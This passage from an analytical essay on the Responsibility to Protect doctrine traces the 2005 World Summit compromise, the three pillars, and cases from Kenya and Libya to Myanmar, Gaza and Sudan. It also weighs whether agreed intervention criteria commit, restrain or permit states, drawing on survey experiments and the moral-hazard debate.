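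Pollentine called the agreement "more cosmetic than transformational" and doubted that most governments had changed their minds. Because the Summit dealt with dozens of reforms at once, governments that disliked R2P had to use their limited time and influence elsewhere. Many let it through because they believed it changed nothing. Dirk Jan van den Berg, a Dutch diplomat who followed the talks, told Pollentine that states had never embraced R2P "in the sense of wow this is fantastic". Later events support Pollentine's doubts. By the end of 2005, Algeria and Egypt were already arguing that they had agreed only to keep discussing R2P. When Luck became special adviser in 2008, a General Assembly committee insisted on removing "responsibility to protect" from his job title.

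The sceptics are right about the law, but they underrate a modest political gain. In 1999 a government could tell the General Assembly that its treatment of its own people was nobody else's business. A government that said so after 2005 had to explain why it had endorsed a text that rejected that claim.

The text did much less about the two failures that had started the debate, Kosovo and Rwanda. In his 2006 article, Bellamy attributed the consensus to lobbying by the Commission's supporters, the endorsements from Annan and the Panel, an emerging consensus in the African Union, and the American position. Each of these changed the doctrine, and Bellamy concluded that the result would do little to prevent another Kosovo or another Rwanda. The Summit text neither restrains the veto nor provides another authority when a veto blocks action, as in Kosovo, and it does not oblige anyone to act when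 nobody wants to, as in Rwanda.

### What it cost to drop the tests

In 2008 Bellamy argued that the loss of the criteria hardly mattered. He examined three things that they were supposed to do:

- Create an expectation of action in the worst cases. The four crimes already do this, and agreement on a threshold does not settle whether a crisis has crossed it or what to do next. Over Darfur, China had threatened to veto even sanctions and no-fly zones.
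- Legitimize intervention without the Council. Most states would never have agreed to this, and in a real dispute the intervening states would say that they had met the criteria and their critics would deny it.
- Prevent abuse. Now that the Council has to authorize any intervention, its voting rules and the veto are protection enough. The nearest thing Bellamy could find to an abusive mission with Council approval was France's operation in Rwanda in 1994, and its main fault was that it protected too few people.

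The first two arguments are strong, but the third is weaker because a vote controls whether an operation begins, not how the intervening states conduct it. NATO's campaign in Libya exposed this problem three years after Bellamy wrote, and Brazil responded by trying to bring back criteria.

Even Evans seems ambivalent about the Summit's text. He calls the criteria its most important omission, but also says there is "no substance" to the complaint that it fell short of the Commission's aspirations. The text clearly did fall short on military force, since it kept almost nothing of the precautionary tests.

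Supporters of R2P had very little chance of keeping the tests, because the United States, Russia and China all opposed them and the Summit adopted its document by consensus. If supporters had insisted on the tests, there would probably have been no agreement at all. It is therefore slightly misleading to say that they traded the tests for every UN member's endorsement of the principle.

### The three pillars

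The wording of the two paragraphs was so tangled that Evans called it "an almost impenetrable dog's breakfast". Luck, who worked as special adviser for a salary of one dollar a year, gave them a clearer structure. He drafted *Implementing the Responsibility to Protect*, which Annan's successor, Ban Ki-moon, presented to the General Assembly in January 2009. It divided R2P into three pillars:

1. Each state is responsible for protecting its population from the four atrocity crimes and from incitement to them.
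2. Other states and international organizations help it to do so, for example by training its institutions or assisting it before a conflict breaks out.
3. If a state is manifestly failing to protect its population, UN members respond in a "timely and decisive" way.

The pillars are equally important and are not a sequence, so the Council does not have to wait for assistance to fail before it responds. Luck called the approach "narrow but deep" because it would cover only the four crimes but use every tool available under the UN Charter. Even the third pillar consists mostly of measures other than war, such as mediation, fact-finding, criminal prosecution and sanctions.

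This was a major change of emphasis. By Bellamy's count, the Commission had devoted 32 of its report's 85 pages to intervention and nine to prevention. Luck's scheme made military force one option within one of the three pillars. Preventing an atrocity is better than stopping one halfway through, and the change also made political sense. Governments that feared invasion had little reason to object to offers of training and early warning, and Luck expected the first two pillars to become routine well before the third.

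But the pillars do not help anyone decide when force is justified. Pollentine criticized the 2009 report for defining R2P as broadly as possible to loosen its association with force. Luck admitted that people might doubt R2P's value if the UN applied it only to easier cases. He acknowledged that R2P had guided the UN's work in Kenya, where fighting followed an election at the turn of 2008, but not in Darfur, where mass violence continued, even though a 2006 Security Council resolution on Darfur had referred to it. He attributed this partly to the war in Darfur having begun before the Summit. He was more optimistic about the Security Council and predicted that the veto would become "an increasingly unattractive recourse", but the permanent members have since used it more often.

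## What happened in practice, from Kenya to Sudan

Since 2005 governments have spent far more time arguing about mediation, sanctions and aid under the Responsibility to Protect (R2P) than about force. The Security Council has only once both used the language of R2P and authorized force against a functioning government without its consent, in Libya in 2011. The Commission's six tests help explain what went wrong there, and why outsiders did so little in several worse crises.

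### Kenya: mediation without force

On 30 December 2007 Kenya's electoral commission declared President Mwai Kibaki the winner of an election that many Kenyans believed his rival, Raila Odinga, had won. Over the next two months, ethnic attacks and police shootings killed more than 1,100 people and drove hundreds of thousands from their homes. The senior American diplomat for Africa called the expulsion of Kibaki's ethnic group, the Kikuyu, from parts of the Rift Valley ethnic cleansing. The French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, asked the Security Council to act in the name of R2P, as he did after Cyclone Nargis in May 2008.

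The Council did little more than issue a statement. The African Union sent a team of mediators led by Kofi Annan, who had left the UN a year earlier. He reached Nairobi on 22 January, and on 28 February Kibaki and Odinga agreed to share power, with Odinga as prime minister. The violence largely stopped. Annan later described his mediation as a successful example of R2P.

Kenya might not have met the just cause threshold for military action. The death toll was well below that of most crises in which governments have considered intervening, although the expulsions might have qualified as ethnic cleansing. Nobody had to settle the question, because mediation worked within weeks and an invasion would therefore have failed the last-resort test.

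R2P's share of the credit is harder to judge. African governments had mediated in civil conflicts long before 2005, and Kenya's landlocked neighbours depended on its port and roads. R2P probably added some urgency, but the mediation could easily have happened without it. Efforts to punish those responsible failed. The International Criminal Court charged Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, who won the 2013 election together, and both cases later collapsed.

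### Libya: acting on a prediction

Libyan security forces shot protesters in February 2011, and the protests became an armed rebellion against Muammar Gaddafi. On 26 February the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1970, which imposed an arms embargo, froze the assets of Gaddafi and members of his family, and referred Libya to the International Criminal Court. Government forces then fought their way to the outskirts of Benghazi, the main rebel city. On 12 March the Arab League asked for a no-fly zone, according to a British parliamentary account that the West African think tank WATHI reproduced.

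The Council adopted Resolution 1973 on 17 March by 10 votes to 0, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining. The resolution authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but ruled out a foreign occupation force. Western aircraft began bombing on 19 March. Britain's House of Commons approved British participation two days later, by 557 votes to 13.

The intervention clearly passed the test of right authority. Just cause was less certain, because the case rested mainly on killing that had not yet happened. Gaddafi had promised to hunt his opponents "house by house", and on the day of the vote he said his troops would show no mercy in Benghazi. He also offered to spare rebels who laid down their weapons. Governments that favoured intervention gave more weight to his threats than to this offer, which was understandable after his forces had shot unarmed protesters.

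In September 2016 the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee concluded that the British government had not based its Libya policy on accurate intelligence. According to the committee, quoted in The Nation's *The UK's Devastating New Report on NATO's Regime-Change War in Libya*, the government had failed to see that "the threat to civilians was overstated". The committee noted that Gaddafi's forces had retaken other towns without massacring their inhabitants, and that most of the casualties elsewhere were men, which suggested that his troops were mainly targeting fighters.

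This is useful evidence, but Benghazi was the centre of the rebellion, and Gaddafi had more reason to take revenge there than in a small town on the way. The committee also had five years to examine a decision that governments made in days. The Foreign Office replied that Gaddafi was unpredictable and had the means and motivation to carry out his threats. That is a reasonable case for treating a massacre as a serious risk, but it does not justify the certainty with which Western leaders predicted one. The Commission had asked for clear evidence that large-scale killing was likely.

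The case that force was a last resort was strong in March and weaker afterwards. The Council authorized force only 19 days after it imposed sanctions, but sanctions could not have stopped an army already near the city. Once the bombing had halted that army, there was more time to negotiate. In April Gaddafi accepted in principle an African Union plan for a ceasefire and talks. The rebels rejected it because it did not require him to leave. They had reason to be suspicious, since he had broken ceasefires before, but the intervening governments made little effort to test the offer.

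By mid-April the American, British and French leaders had adopted a larger aim than protecting civilians. They wrote in a joint article that they could not imagine a future for Libya with Gaddafi in power. France supplied weapons to the rebels, who took Tripoli in August. On 20 October NATO aircraft struck Gaddafi's convoy as it fled his home town of Sirte, and rebels captured and killed him. The Foreign Affairs Committee concluded that a limited operation to protect civilians had drifted into regime change. Supporters could answer that civilians would have remained in danger as long as Gaddafi commanded an army. This is a serious argument, but the governments had not presented it to the Council in March, and the states that abstained would probably not have let a resolution based on it pass.

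People still disagree about whether the intervention in Libya did more good than harm. The Congressional Research Service's *Libya* (2016) reported that nearly five years later the country still had no political consensus, and that American military action there against Islamic State and other extremists might expand. The political scientist Alan Kuperman argued in *A Model Humanitarian Intervention?* (2013) that the rebels had been close to defeat in March 2011, and that NATO multiplied the death toll at least sevenfold by prolonging the war. Shadi Hamid, another political scientist, defended the intervention in *Everyone says the Libya intervention was a failure. They're wrong* (2016). He thought critics should compare Libya with how it would have turned out without the intervention, which he expected would have been more like Syria.

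Both arguments depend on what Gaddafi would have done in Benghazi. Kuperman assumes a government victory would have ended most of the killing, while Hamid assumes it would not have. Neither assumption can be proved. The lack of planning for the period after Gaddafi's fall is easier to judge, because the risk of disorder was obvious after Iraq.

### Côte d'Ivoire: peacekeepers against a president

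The Council authorized force again two weeks later in Côte d'Ivoire, where UN troops were already deployed. Alassane Ouattara had won the November 2010 presidential election, according to the electoral commission and the UN, but the incumbent, Laurent Gbagbo, refused to leave office. About 3,000 people died in the violence that followed. On 30 March 2011 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1975, which imposed sanctions on Gbagbo and confirmed that peacekeepers could use all necessary means to protect civilians, including by preventing attacks with heavy weapons.

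On 4 April UN and French helicopters began firing on Gbagbo's heavy weapons in Abidjan, the largest city. Ouattara's forces arrested Gbagbo a week later. The last-resort test was easier to satisfy than in Libya, because African governments had spent four months trying to persuade Gbagbo to step down. Ouattara, whom other governments recognized as president, had also consented to the intervention.

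Right intention was more doubtful. Gbagbo's forces had shelled civilian areas, so destroying their artillery fell within the mandate. But it also helped Ouattara win the war, and in late March fighters on his side had taken part in massacring hundreds of people in the western town of Duékoué. Russia had voted for the resolution but questioned whether peacekeepers could lawfully take sides. The International Criminal Court tried Gbagbo and acquitted him in 2019, but it has not tried any of Ouattara's commanders.

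### Syria: no agreement on even mild pressure

Syrian forces began shooting protesters in March 2011, the same month the Council authorized force in Libya. The Council did not vote on a draft resolution until 4 October, when Russia and China vetoed it. The draft condemned the repression and mentioned possible sanctions, but did not authorize force. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, said the Council could not consider Syria separately from the Libyan experience. Russia and China vetoed two more drafts in 2012, and in May 2014 they blocked a referral to the International Criminal Court that the 13 other members supported.

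Russia's complaint about Libya was genuine, but it is unlikely to explain all these vetoes. Bashar al-Assad's government was an ally that bought Russian weapons and gave the Russian navy a base on the Mediterranean. Russia also kept blocking measures, such as the referral to the court, that could not have turned into a bombing campaign. Libya gave Russia a good argument for vetoes it had other reasons to cast, and made other governments more willing to listen. Brazil, India and South Africa abstained on the October draft.

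By 2012 the killing in Syria clearly met the just cause threshold. The UN human rights office later estimated that the war killed more than 306,000 civilians in its first ten years, an average of over 80 a day, and estimates that include fighters are much higher. The reasonable prospects test was the hardest to satisfy. Assad had strong air defences and the support of Iran and Russia, and the rebels were divided and included jihadists. A large intervention might have saved many lives or set off a wider war, and few Western governments wanted to take that risk. Britain later tried to justify limited strikes without the Council's approval, but this did not change their reluctance to intervene on a large scale.

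The Council did agree on some measures, including the removal of Syria's declared chemical weapons and, from July 2014, deliveries of UN aid across the border without the government's consent. It also kept using R2P language. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *R2P References in United Nations Security Council Resolutions and Presidential Statements* (2026) lists seven resolutions on Syria from 2014 to 2018. All seven affirmed that the Syrian authorities had the primary responsibility to protect the population, at a time when those authorities were killing a large share of the civilians who died. Assad's government fell to a rebel offensive in December 2024, without any intervention under R2P.

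### Brazil and China try to restore the tests

The dispute over Libya led to two attempts to revive conditions that the Summit had dropped. Brazil, then an elected member of the Council, circulated a paper, *Responsibility while Protecting*, in November 2011. In June 2012 Ruan Zongze, a scholar at the Chinese foreign ministry's think tank, published a Chinese version, "responsible protection". Both proposals added a way to supervise an operation after it began, which the Commission had largely neglected.

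| | Commission, 2001 | Brazil, 2011 | Ruan, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last resort | Reasonable grounds to believe that lesser measures would fail | Exhaust all peaceful means first | Exhaust diplomatic and political means first |
| Intention | Primarily to halt or avert suffering | Keep to the objectives the Council sets | Protect civilians, not a party or armed group; do not overthrow the government |
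| Balance of harm | Not likely to do more harm than holding back | Never cause more harm than the operation was meant to prevent | Never create a greater humanitarian disaster |
| Authority | Security Council first, with possible alternatives | Security Council, or exceptionally the General Assembly | Security Council only |
| Supervision | Tests apply mainly at the outset | Council monitors how states interpret and carry out the mandate | UN monitors, evaluates and holds states to account |

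Brazil's version of last resort was stricter than the Commission's. It required states to work through the three pillars in order, from prevention to assistance to a collective response. Applied literally, this would have stopped the Council from acting quickly when a massacre was about to begin. It also contradicted Ban Ki-moon, who had written in his 2009 report that the pillars were not a sequence. Western governments and many supporters of R2P therefore objected, and in 2012 Brazil softened the requirement. As late as 2021, Ecuador's delegate told the General Assembly that states should follow the pillars chronologically, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Declares 2022 International Year of Glass*.

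Monitoring was the more valuable part of the proposal, because a test that governments apply only before a war cannot stop the war's aims from changing. The United States, Britain and France had little interest in it, since they would have had to explain their operations to Russia and China while their own forces were fighting. The veto also made it hard to design a procedure. If the Council had to vote to stop an operation, a permanent member taking part could veto the decision. Resolution 1973 had no expiry date, so the authorization for Libya lasted until the Council ended it in late October 2011, after Gaddafi's death. If a mandate instead expired every few months unless renewed, any permanent member could end the operation by vetoing the renewal, and governments might hesitate to send troops on those terms.

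Neither proposal came to a vote. Brazil left the Council at the end of 2011, did not submit a draft resolution, and lost interest after its foreign minister, Antonio Patriota, left office in 2013. China never formally adopted Ruan's paper as a proposal to the UN. The deadlock over Syria also made the question less urgent, because the Council was not going to approve another operation like the one in Libya. Gareth Evans thought Brazil's idea offered the best chance of rebuilding agreement between the two sides. He may have been right, but both sides preferred the existing arrangement, under which Western governments could run an authorized operation as they wished and Russia and China could veto the next one.

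### Myanmar: two appeals for protection

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh, most of them within about two months. A UN fact-finding mission later said prosecutors should investigate the country's senior generals for genocide. The campaign met both of the Commission's triggers, large-scale killing and ethnic cleansing.

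The Council's first formal response was a statement on 6 November, which stressed "the primary responsibility of the Government of Myanmar to protect its population". China would probably have vetoed anything stronger. An invasion of a country on China's border would also have been unlikely to succeed, and no government proposed one. The Council did not impose an arms embargo, though it could have done so at much lower risk.

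Myanmar's army overthrew the civilian government in February 2021, and some protesters carried signs asking for R2P. Almost two years later, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2669, which demanded an end to the violence but imposed no sanctions. Myanmar's UN ambassador, Kyaw Moe Tun, who still represents the overthrown government, renewed the appeal for R2P in July 2026, according to DVB's *Myanmar UN Envoy urges decisive R2P action, reports surge in military atrocities* (2026). He said the army had killed more than 8,100 people since the coup and carried out over 1,100 air attacks between April and June.

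He argued, in terms close to the Summit text, that after five years of diplomacy peaceful means had proved inadequate and the authorities were manifestly failing to protect their people. He asked for a resolution under Chapter VII and an end to sales of arms and jet fuel to the army, but not for foreign troops. The Summit text does not require the Council to act, even on the facts he presented.

### Gaza: a threshold without an intervention

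Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, led an attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 that killed about 1,200 people. Gaza's health ministry, whose figures do not separate fighters from civilians, counted more than 70,000 Palestinian deaths from Israel's military campaign by the end of November 2025. A UN inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide, which Israel rejects. As in Darfur, the dispute over genocide does not affect whether the Commission's threshold was met.

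No government seriously proposed using force against Israel. The reasonable prospects test would have ruled it out, because Israel has American support and is generally believed to have nuclear weapons. That does not explain why the Council took so long to apply milder pressure. The United States repeatedly vetoed drafts calling for a ceasefire, and Israel's defenders argued that Israel was lawfully defending itself and that Hamas endangered civilians by fighting among them. R2P does not settle that argument, but a right to self-defence would not excuse atrocity crimes.

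On 17 November 2025 the Council adopted Resolution 2803, which endorsed an American plan for Gaza and authorized a temporary international force there. The Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Israel & the Middle East 2000-Present* records a vote of 13 to 0, with Russia and China abstaining. Neither this resolution nor any other on Gaza appears on the Global Centre's list. The Council can therefore approve a force for a territory where there has been mass killing without mentioning R2P.

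### Sudan: warnings without protection

Sudan resembles Rwanda more than Syria. The war between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) began in April 2023, and governments had detailed warnings about El Fasher long before the RSF captured it and began killing its people in October 2025. In June 2024 the Council demanded an end to the siege, with Russia abstaining and no member voting against, but the RSF ignored the demand. Russia did veto a British and Sierra Leonean draft on protecting civilians in November 2024, but that draft would not have sent a protection force either.

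UN investigators had recommended such a force in September 2024. The next month the Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the Council that the conditions for deploying one successfully did not exist. He was probably right, because Sudan is huge, both sides had foreign suppliers and neither would have welcomed the troops. An even more basic obstacle was that no group of states was ready to send a force to El Fasher, even with the Council's permission. An operation to protect one city or an escape route might have had better prospects than one covering the whole country, but governments did not prepare one.

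In July 2026 Germany warned that another city, El Obeid, east of Darfur, was under continuous attack and at risk of a full-scale assault and large-scale atrocities. Germany and its partners had called an urgent debate in the Human Rights Council the week before. Britain mentioned £3 million for civil society groups in Sudan and a new coalition for atrocity prevention. These measures may help document crimes or hold people responsible later, but they could not physically stop an attack.

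### What a hundred resolutions amount to

The Global Centre counted 100 Security Council resolutions that referred to R2P by 29 May 2026, only four of them from before the Libyan crisis of 2011. This increase is weak evidence that the doctrine became much stronger, because in most of the references the Council says only that a particular government has the primary responsibility to protect its own people. Few governments object to that statement, and it does not commit the Council to anything.

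The details of the list are less encouraging. In the passages the Centre quotes, only seven resolutions refer to the Summit's two paragraphs on R2P, the most recent in May 2015. Since the start of 2019, all 26 country-specific references have concerned South Sudan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo or the Central African Republic, where the Council regularly renews peacekeeping mandates or sanctions. For the last two countries, resolutions named some or all of the four atrocity crimes until 2021, but since late 2022 they have mentioned only "international crimes". Sudan last appears in July 2018, almost five years before the present war.

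A count of resolutions therefore measures how often the Council uses the phrase "responsibility to protect". It does not show whether anybody was safer as a result, and it misses action the Council takes without using the phrase. It also gives a routine renewal the same weight as Resolution 1973.

Votes in the General Assembly are better evidence of how many governments accept the doctrine. On 18 May 2021 the Assembly voted 115 to 15, with 28 abstentions, to discuss R2P every year and to request an annual report from the Secretary-General. It was the Assembly's first resolution on R2P since 2009, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect (2022). The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia votes no on UN crimes against humanity resolution* (2021) reported that China, North Korea and Indonesia were among those voting against.

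The vote was about procedure, so it is a poor measure of support for intervention. Indonesia said it still accepted the 2005 text but saw no need for a permanent agenda item. Singapore abstained because it thought formal debates encouraged governments to posture. But Russia said the consensus on R2P had always been fragile and accused some states of acting on their own interpretation of it. At the same meeting, the Assembly authorized up to $198.78 million for the UN and African Union mission that was closing down in Darfur, where war returned less than two years later.

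### The debate in July 2026

Guterres called R2P "an unfulfilled promise" in June 2025, according to Global Issues' *Responsibility to Protect* (2025). A year later he issued the UN's eighteenth report on R2P, which concentrated on making prevention a normal part of government. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the UN Secretary-General's 2026 Report on R2P* (2026) lists recommendations on early warning, minority rights, independent courts and officials responsible for atrocity prevention. The report also supported using the veto with restraint and turning to the General Assembly when the Security Council fails to act. The summary mentions no criteria for deciding when to use force.

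The Assembly debated the report on 6 July. Fifty states and two regional organizations spoke, on behalf of 89 countries, and most supported the doctrine, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the 2026 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting* (2026). Unlike in earlier years, very few named a particular crisis, which the Centre attributed partly to shorter speaking times. The main exception was Gaza and the other Palestinian territories, over which 20 speakers representing 68 states complained of double standards.

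This criticism came from supporters of R2P as well as opponents. Qatar, which was about to co-chair the doctrine's group of supporters, called Palestinian suffering a true test of R2P's credibility. Pakistan said governments that had once favoured even unilateral intervention were now unwilling to carry out the collective responsibility they had accepted in 2005. Rwanda's delegate argued that the world had early warning but lacked early action, which is a fair description of what happened in El Fasher.

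Cuba rejected the doctrine outright. Its delegate objected that there were no clear criteria for who decides when R2P applies, according to the United Nations' *Responsibility to Protect Begins at Home, Speakers Tell General Assembly*. Cuba considers the whole idea a pretext for intervention, so it was not asking for the Commission's tests back. But its complaint is partly accurate, because the Summit text names the Security Council as the body that decides on force but gives it almost no guidance on how to decide.

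### Force in 2026

R2P does not appear to have been the official justification for any major use of force in 2026. In January American troops seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas, and the US government described the raid as a law enforcement operation. At the end of February the United States and Israel attacked Iran. President Trump had promised in January to come to the rescue of Iranian protesters, which sounded like a humanitarian argument, but the two governments justified the attack mainly by the threat they said Iran posed. At the UN General Assembly's morning session on 6 July, no speaker defended any use of force that year as an exercise of R2P, according to the UN transcript.

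This may be because the doctrine offers little to a government acting without the Council's approval, which is a simpler explanation than the doctrine being hard to abuse. The Summit text provides for force only through the Council, so a state that invoked it for a unilateral attack would draw attention to the approval it lacked. A state claiming self-defence avoids this problem, because Article 51 lets it act first and report to the Council afterwards.

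## What agreement in advance does and does not do

Criteria that states agree on before a crisis could serve three purposes. They could commit governments to act when a crisis meets the criteria, restrain governments whose plans don't meet them, or permit action that other states would otherwise condemn. Commitment matters most when no government wants to intervene, as in Rwanda, while restraint and permission matter only when some government already wants to. The same criteria might serve one purpose well and another badly.

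### Commitment

In theory, a government that has publicly accepted a rule faces consequences for ignoring it. Gareth Evans and his fellow commissioners expected agreed tests to make consensus in the Security Council more likely. China and Russia, for example, would find it harder to oppose a genuine rescue if they had already accepted a responsibility to protect people from large-scale killing. Even after the Council split over Libya and Syria, Evans (2013) argued that it could recover a consensus on the hardest cases, where only force might work.

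Bellamy also wanted to make it harder for policymakers to stand aside, according to a Carnegie Council review of books by both men. But he objected to criteria on the grounds that agreeing on a threshold settles neither whether a crisis has crossed it nor what to do next. Kosovo and Darfur lend this objection some support. NATO and Russia disagreed about whether the conflict in Kosovo was grave enough to justify force. Over Darfur, governments more or less agreed on the gravity but not on the remedy or on how far Sudan's government was responsible.

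R2P's own advocates disagreed about Darfur too. In 2006 the International Crisis Group, which Evans led, concluded that armed intervention there did not meet the tests, while other prominent campaigners thought it did. The Council, however, approved missions to Burundi and the Democratic Republic of Congo without any agreed thresholds. Evans could fairly reply that a shared list is still useful because it at least shows people what they are disagreeing about, but that is much less than consensus.

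The consequences of ignoring a rule also depend on who objects. Some scholars had suggested that Russia and China would have felt compelled to abstain if a well-argued resolution on Darfur had come to a vote. Bellamy saw no source for that pressure, since many developing countries and Arab League members supported China's position. Endorsing a norm in general terms commits a government to little. According to *Responsibility to Protect Turns Ten*, China told a General Assembly dialogue in 2014 that R2P was a "prudential norm" and accepted force as a last resort. That same year, China vetoed the referral of Syria to the International Criminal Court.

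Sometimes governments agree on the facts and still do nothing, as they did over El Fasher. Toda Peace Institute's *Reflections on R2P as a New Normative Settling Point* calls R2P the preferred instrument for turning a shocked conscience into decisive collective action. That is R2P's purpose, but its record falls short of it. In fairness to Evans, states never adopted the six tests or accepted a duty to use force, so nobody knows how a real commitment would have worked. But they removed that duty from the Summit text because they did not want it, which suggests that many would have looked for ways around it.

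### Restraint

Ramesh Thakur, Evans's fellow commissioner, thought criteria would make it "more difficult for coalitions of the willing to appropriate the language of humanitarianism". A dishonest government would have to satisfy every test, so critics would need to show only that it had failed one. Many governments feared instead that aggressors would learn what to say from a list of tests.

Governments can claim that their actions will benefit local people, or have their support, without any agreed criteria. Dill, Myers and Schubiger (2026) found in *A Matter of Principle* that American leaders had claimed a benefit to the local population in nearly every major military operation since the Cold War. In 2003 Vice President Dick Cheney predicted that Iraqis would greet American troops as liberators. President Trump told reporters that Canadians liked the idea of joining the United States.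 A rule requiring evidence of local support would have made both claims harder to defend.

Agreed criteria probably help critics expose a false justification for war more than they help governments construct one, but they may not prevent the war. Human Rights Watch rejected the humanitarian case for the Iraq war, and European investigators rejected Russia's case for invading Georgia, but both did so only after the invasions.

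If Bellamy is right that the Council's voting rules are protection enough, criteria could usefully restrain only interventions that the Council has not approved. But governments that bypass the Council usually judge for themselves whether they have met the criteria, as Britain did over Syria. Officials then use the criteria mostly to organize a legal statement. Criteria restrain a government much more if someone else decides whether it has met them.

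### Permission

After the Kosovo war, an independent international commission called NATO's campaign "illegal but legitimate" and proposed criteria under which states could legitimately intervene in extreme emergencies when a veto blocked the Security Council. Bellamy replied that states can already make moral arguments for such interventions, as the United States did when it said that the need to protect Kosovo's Albanians outweighed the legal ban on force. He did not think criteria would have added much.

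Criteria that states merely endorse cannot change the law, but they might make force more acceptable to other governments and to voters. To study voters, researchers describe an imaginary intervention to people, tell some of them that an international body has approved it, and compare the answers. Experiments in the United States, Britain and Japan have generally found that Security Council approval raises support. *Let's Get a Second Opinion* (Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues, 2011) combined ordinary survey data with an experiment and also found that the position of international institutions affected American support for war. A later experiment, *Unpacking the Cues* (Grieco, Matsumura and Tago), asked Americans about a proposed safe zone in Syria and tested UN and NATO backing separately. Respondents' confidence in President Trump appeared to affect how they reacted.

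Voters may respond this way because they treat the Council's approval as a second opinion on their president's judgement, expect other countries to share the burden, or care about international law for its own sake. In each case, their support depends mainly on the body that approves the operation. A government that announces it has passed its own tests doesn't give voters a second opinion or bring in allies.

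The consent of the people to be rescued also affects support. In their experiment, Dill and colleagues asked 3,360 American adults to imagine a US intervention to protect the Braam, a minority in the fictional country of Esor whose own government threatened them with ethnic cleansing. Each respondent saw five pairs of plans and chose one from each pair. The plans varied at random in four ways, with these effects on how often people chose them:

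| What changed in the plan | Effect on the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| Almost all of the Braam consent, instead of almost none | +19 percentage points |
| A 95 per cent chance of success, instead of 50 per cent | +19 points |
| About 2,000 civilian casualties among the Braam, instead of none | −24 points |
| About 2,000 civilian casualties among the ethnic majority, instead of none | −22 points |

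Consent mattered even when the plan would harm no civilians, so respondents did not treat it only as a sign of how harmful the operation would be. It did not matter more as the risks rose, although Dill and colleagues had expected it to. The relative sizes of the effects depend on the numbers they chose, and a narrower range of casualties would probably have had a smaller effect.

The experiment did not test UN approval, and it gave respondents reliable figures that no real government has. Still, it suggests that the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty gave local consent too small a role. The Commission treated the support of the people at risk only as a sign of right intention, whereas many Americans seem to think an intervention needs that support.

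### Rebels who want a massacre

Criteria could also change how people behave before a crisis. In economics, moral hazard means that protection against a risk encourages people to take it. A driver with theft insurance may park on a dangerous street, or arrange for someone to steal the car. Kuperman, in *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention*, argued that the prospect of rescue affects rebels similarly. Some take up arms although they cannot protect their own people, because they expect foreigners to do it. Others provoke the government into killing civilians so that foreigners will intervene. Help often comes too late or is too weak, so the promise of protection causes some of the atrocities it is meant to prevent.

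The argument assumes that mass killing is often a response to rebellion. Kuperman cited a study by the political scientists Barbara Harff and Ted Gurr in which the victims' group had challenged the state's authority in at least 30 of 44 episodes between 1943 and 1988. He also noted that the vast majority of groups that suffer discrimination never rebel. To find out why two vulnerable groups had rebelled, he interviewed at least a dozen leaders of each and checked their accounts against press reports and their political opponents' testimony.

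The first group was the Bosnian Muslims. In February and March 1992 their leaders accepted and then abandoned a European plan to divide Bosnia into ethnic cantons before it left Yugoslavia. The plan would have given Muslim cantons 44 per cent of the land, equal to their share of the population. Serb leaders had threatened a devastating war if Bosnia seceded without such a deal, and the Muslims knew they could not win such a war alone. But all the Muslim officials he interviewed said they had believed that international recognition would bring protection. Omer Behmen, an influential figure in the ruling party, said the aim was to "put up a fight for long enough to bring in the international community". Most expected the war to kill several thousand people, but it killed about 100,000. In 1995 the Muslim leaders accepted a division similar to the one they had abandoned in 1992.

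Kosovo's Albanians suffered much worse discrimination but avoided armed rebellion for most of the 1990s. Their main leader, Ibrahim Rugova, thought an uprising would end in a massacre. The Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) began shooting Serbian police regularly in late 1997. One of its founders told Kuperman that the attacks had no military value and were meant to make the enemy "more vicious". Dugi Gorani, an Albanian negotiator, recalled a foreign diplomat telling him that Kosovo would not get a permanent foreign presence until it passed "the quota of five thousand deaths". After NATO threatened to bomb in 1999, Serb forces killed about 10,000 Albanians and expelled some 850,000. NATO's bombing campaign then forced the Serb troops out.

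This is strong evidence that some rebels tried to attract a rescue, but weaker evidence about the effect of criteria, because both wars began before the Commission existed. The Bosnian leaders hoped for intervention because of the Gulf War, the protection of Iraq's Kurds in 1991 and encouragement from American officials. The diplomat's remark to Gorani is the closest thing in either case to a known threshold, and it was one man's private opinion. Two wars in the same region are also a small sample. Kuperman accepted that humanitarian intervention had saved thousands of lives and might have deterred other killing.

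### Disputes over moral hazard

Critics have questioned whether the mechanism works as Kuperman described. If rebels can see that foreigners are likely to intervene, so can the government. It should then offer better terms or hold back its troops, so the threat of intervention should change the settlement without making war more likely. Kuperman recognized this puzzle and listed six possible answers, including that each side believes what it wants to believe, or that the government accepts the risk of intervention in order to frighten other minorities. These answers are plausible, but they mean that the prospect of rescue leads to a massacre only in combination with something else, such as a miscalculation.

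Other critics object to the term "moral hazard" because insurers face this problem mainly when they cannot see what their customers are doing, whereas rebel attacks are usually public. The objection is right about the economics, but the practical problem remains. In Kosovo, NATO described the KLA in confidential minutes as the main initiator of the violence, yet it could not easily use the KLA's provocation as a reason to refuse to protect Albanian civilians.

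Ruling out intervention also carries a risk. *The Road to Hell?* (Kydd and Straus, 2013) mathematically models the debate over intervention, whose supporters argue that a credible threat deters governments from committing atrocities. If outsiders promise never to intervene, they remove both an incentive for rebels and a restraint on governments.

The form of the intervention may matter more than the existence of a threshold. According to *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization*, another modelling paper, interventions that make war less destructive for everyone increase the probability of conflict. In *Penalizing Atrocities*, Kydd (2022) modelled two policies for a war like Syria's. One punishes the killing of civilians. The other strengthens the weaker side until both sides accept that they cannot win. In the model, this second policy prolongs the war and leads the government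 to commit more atrocities. In theory, then, outsiders should punish atrocities without helping the rebels to win. But this is hard to do from the air, because destroying the artillery that shells a city also helps the rebels inside it.

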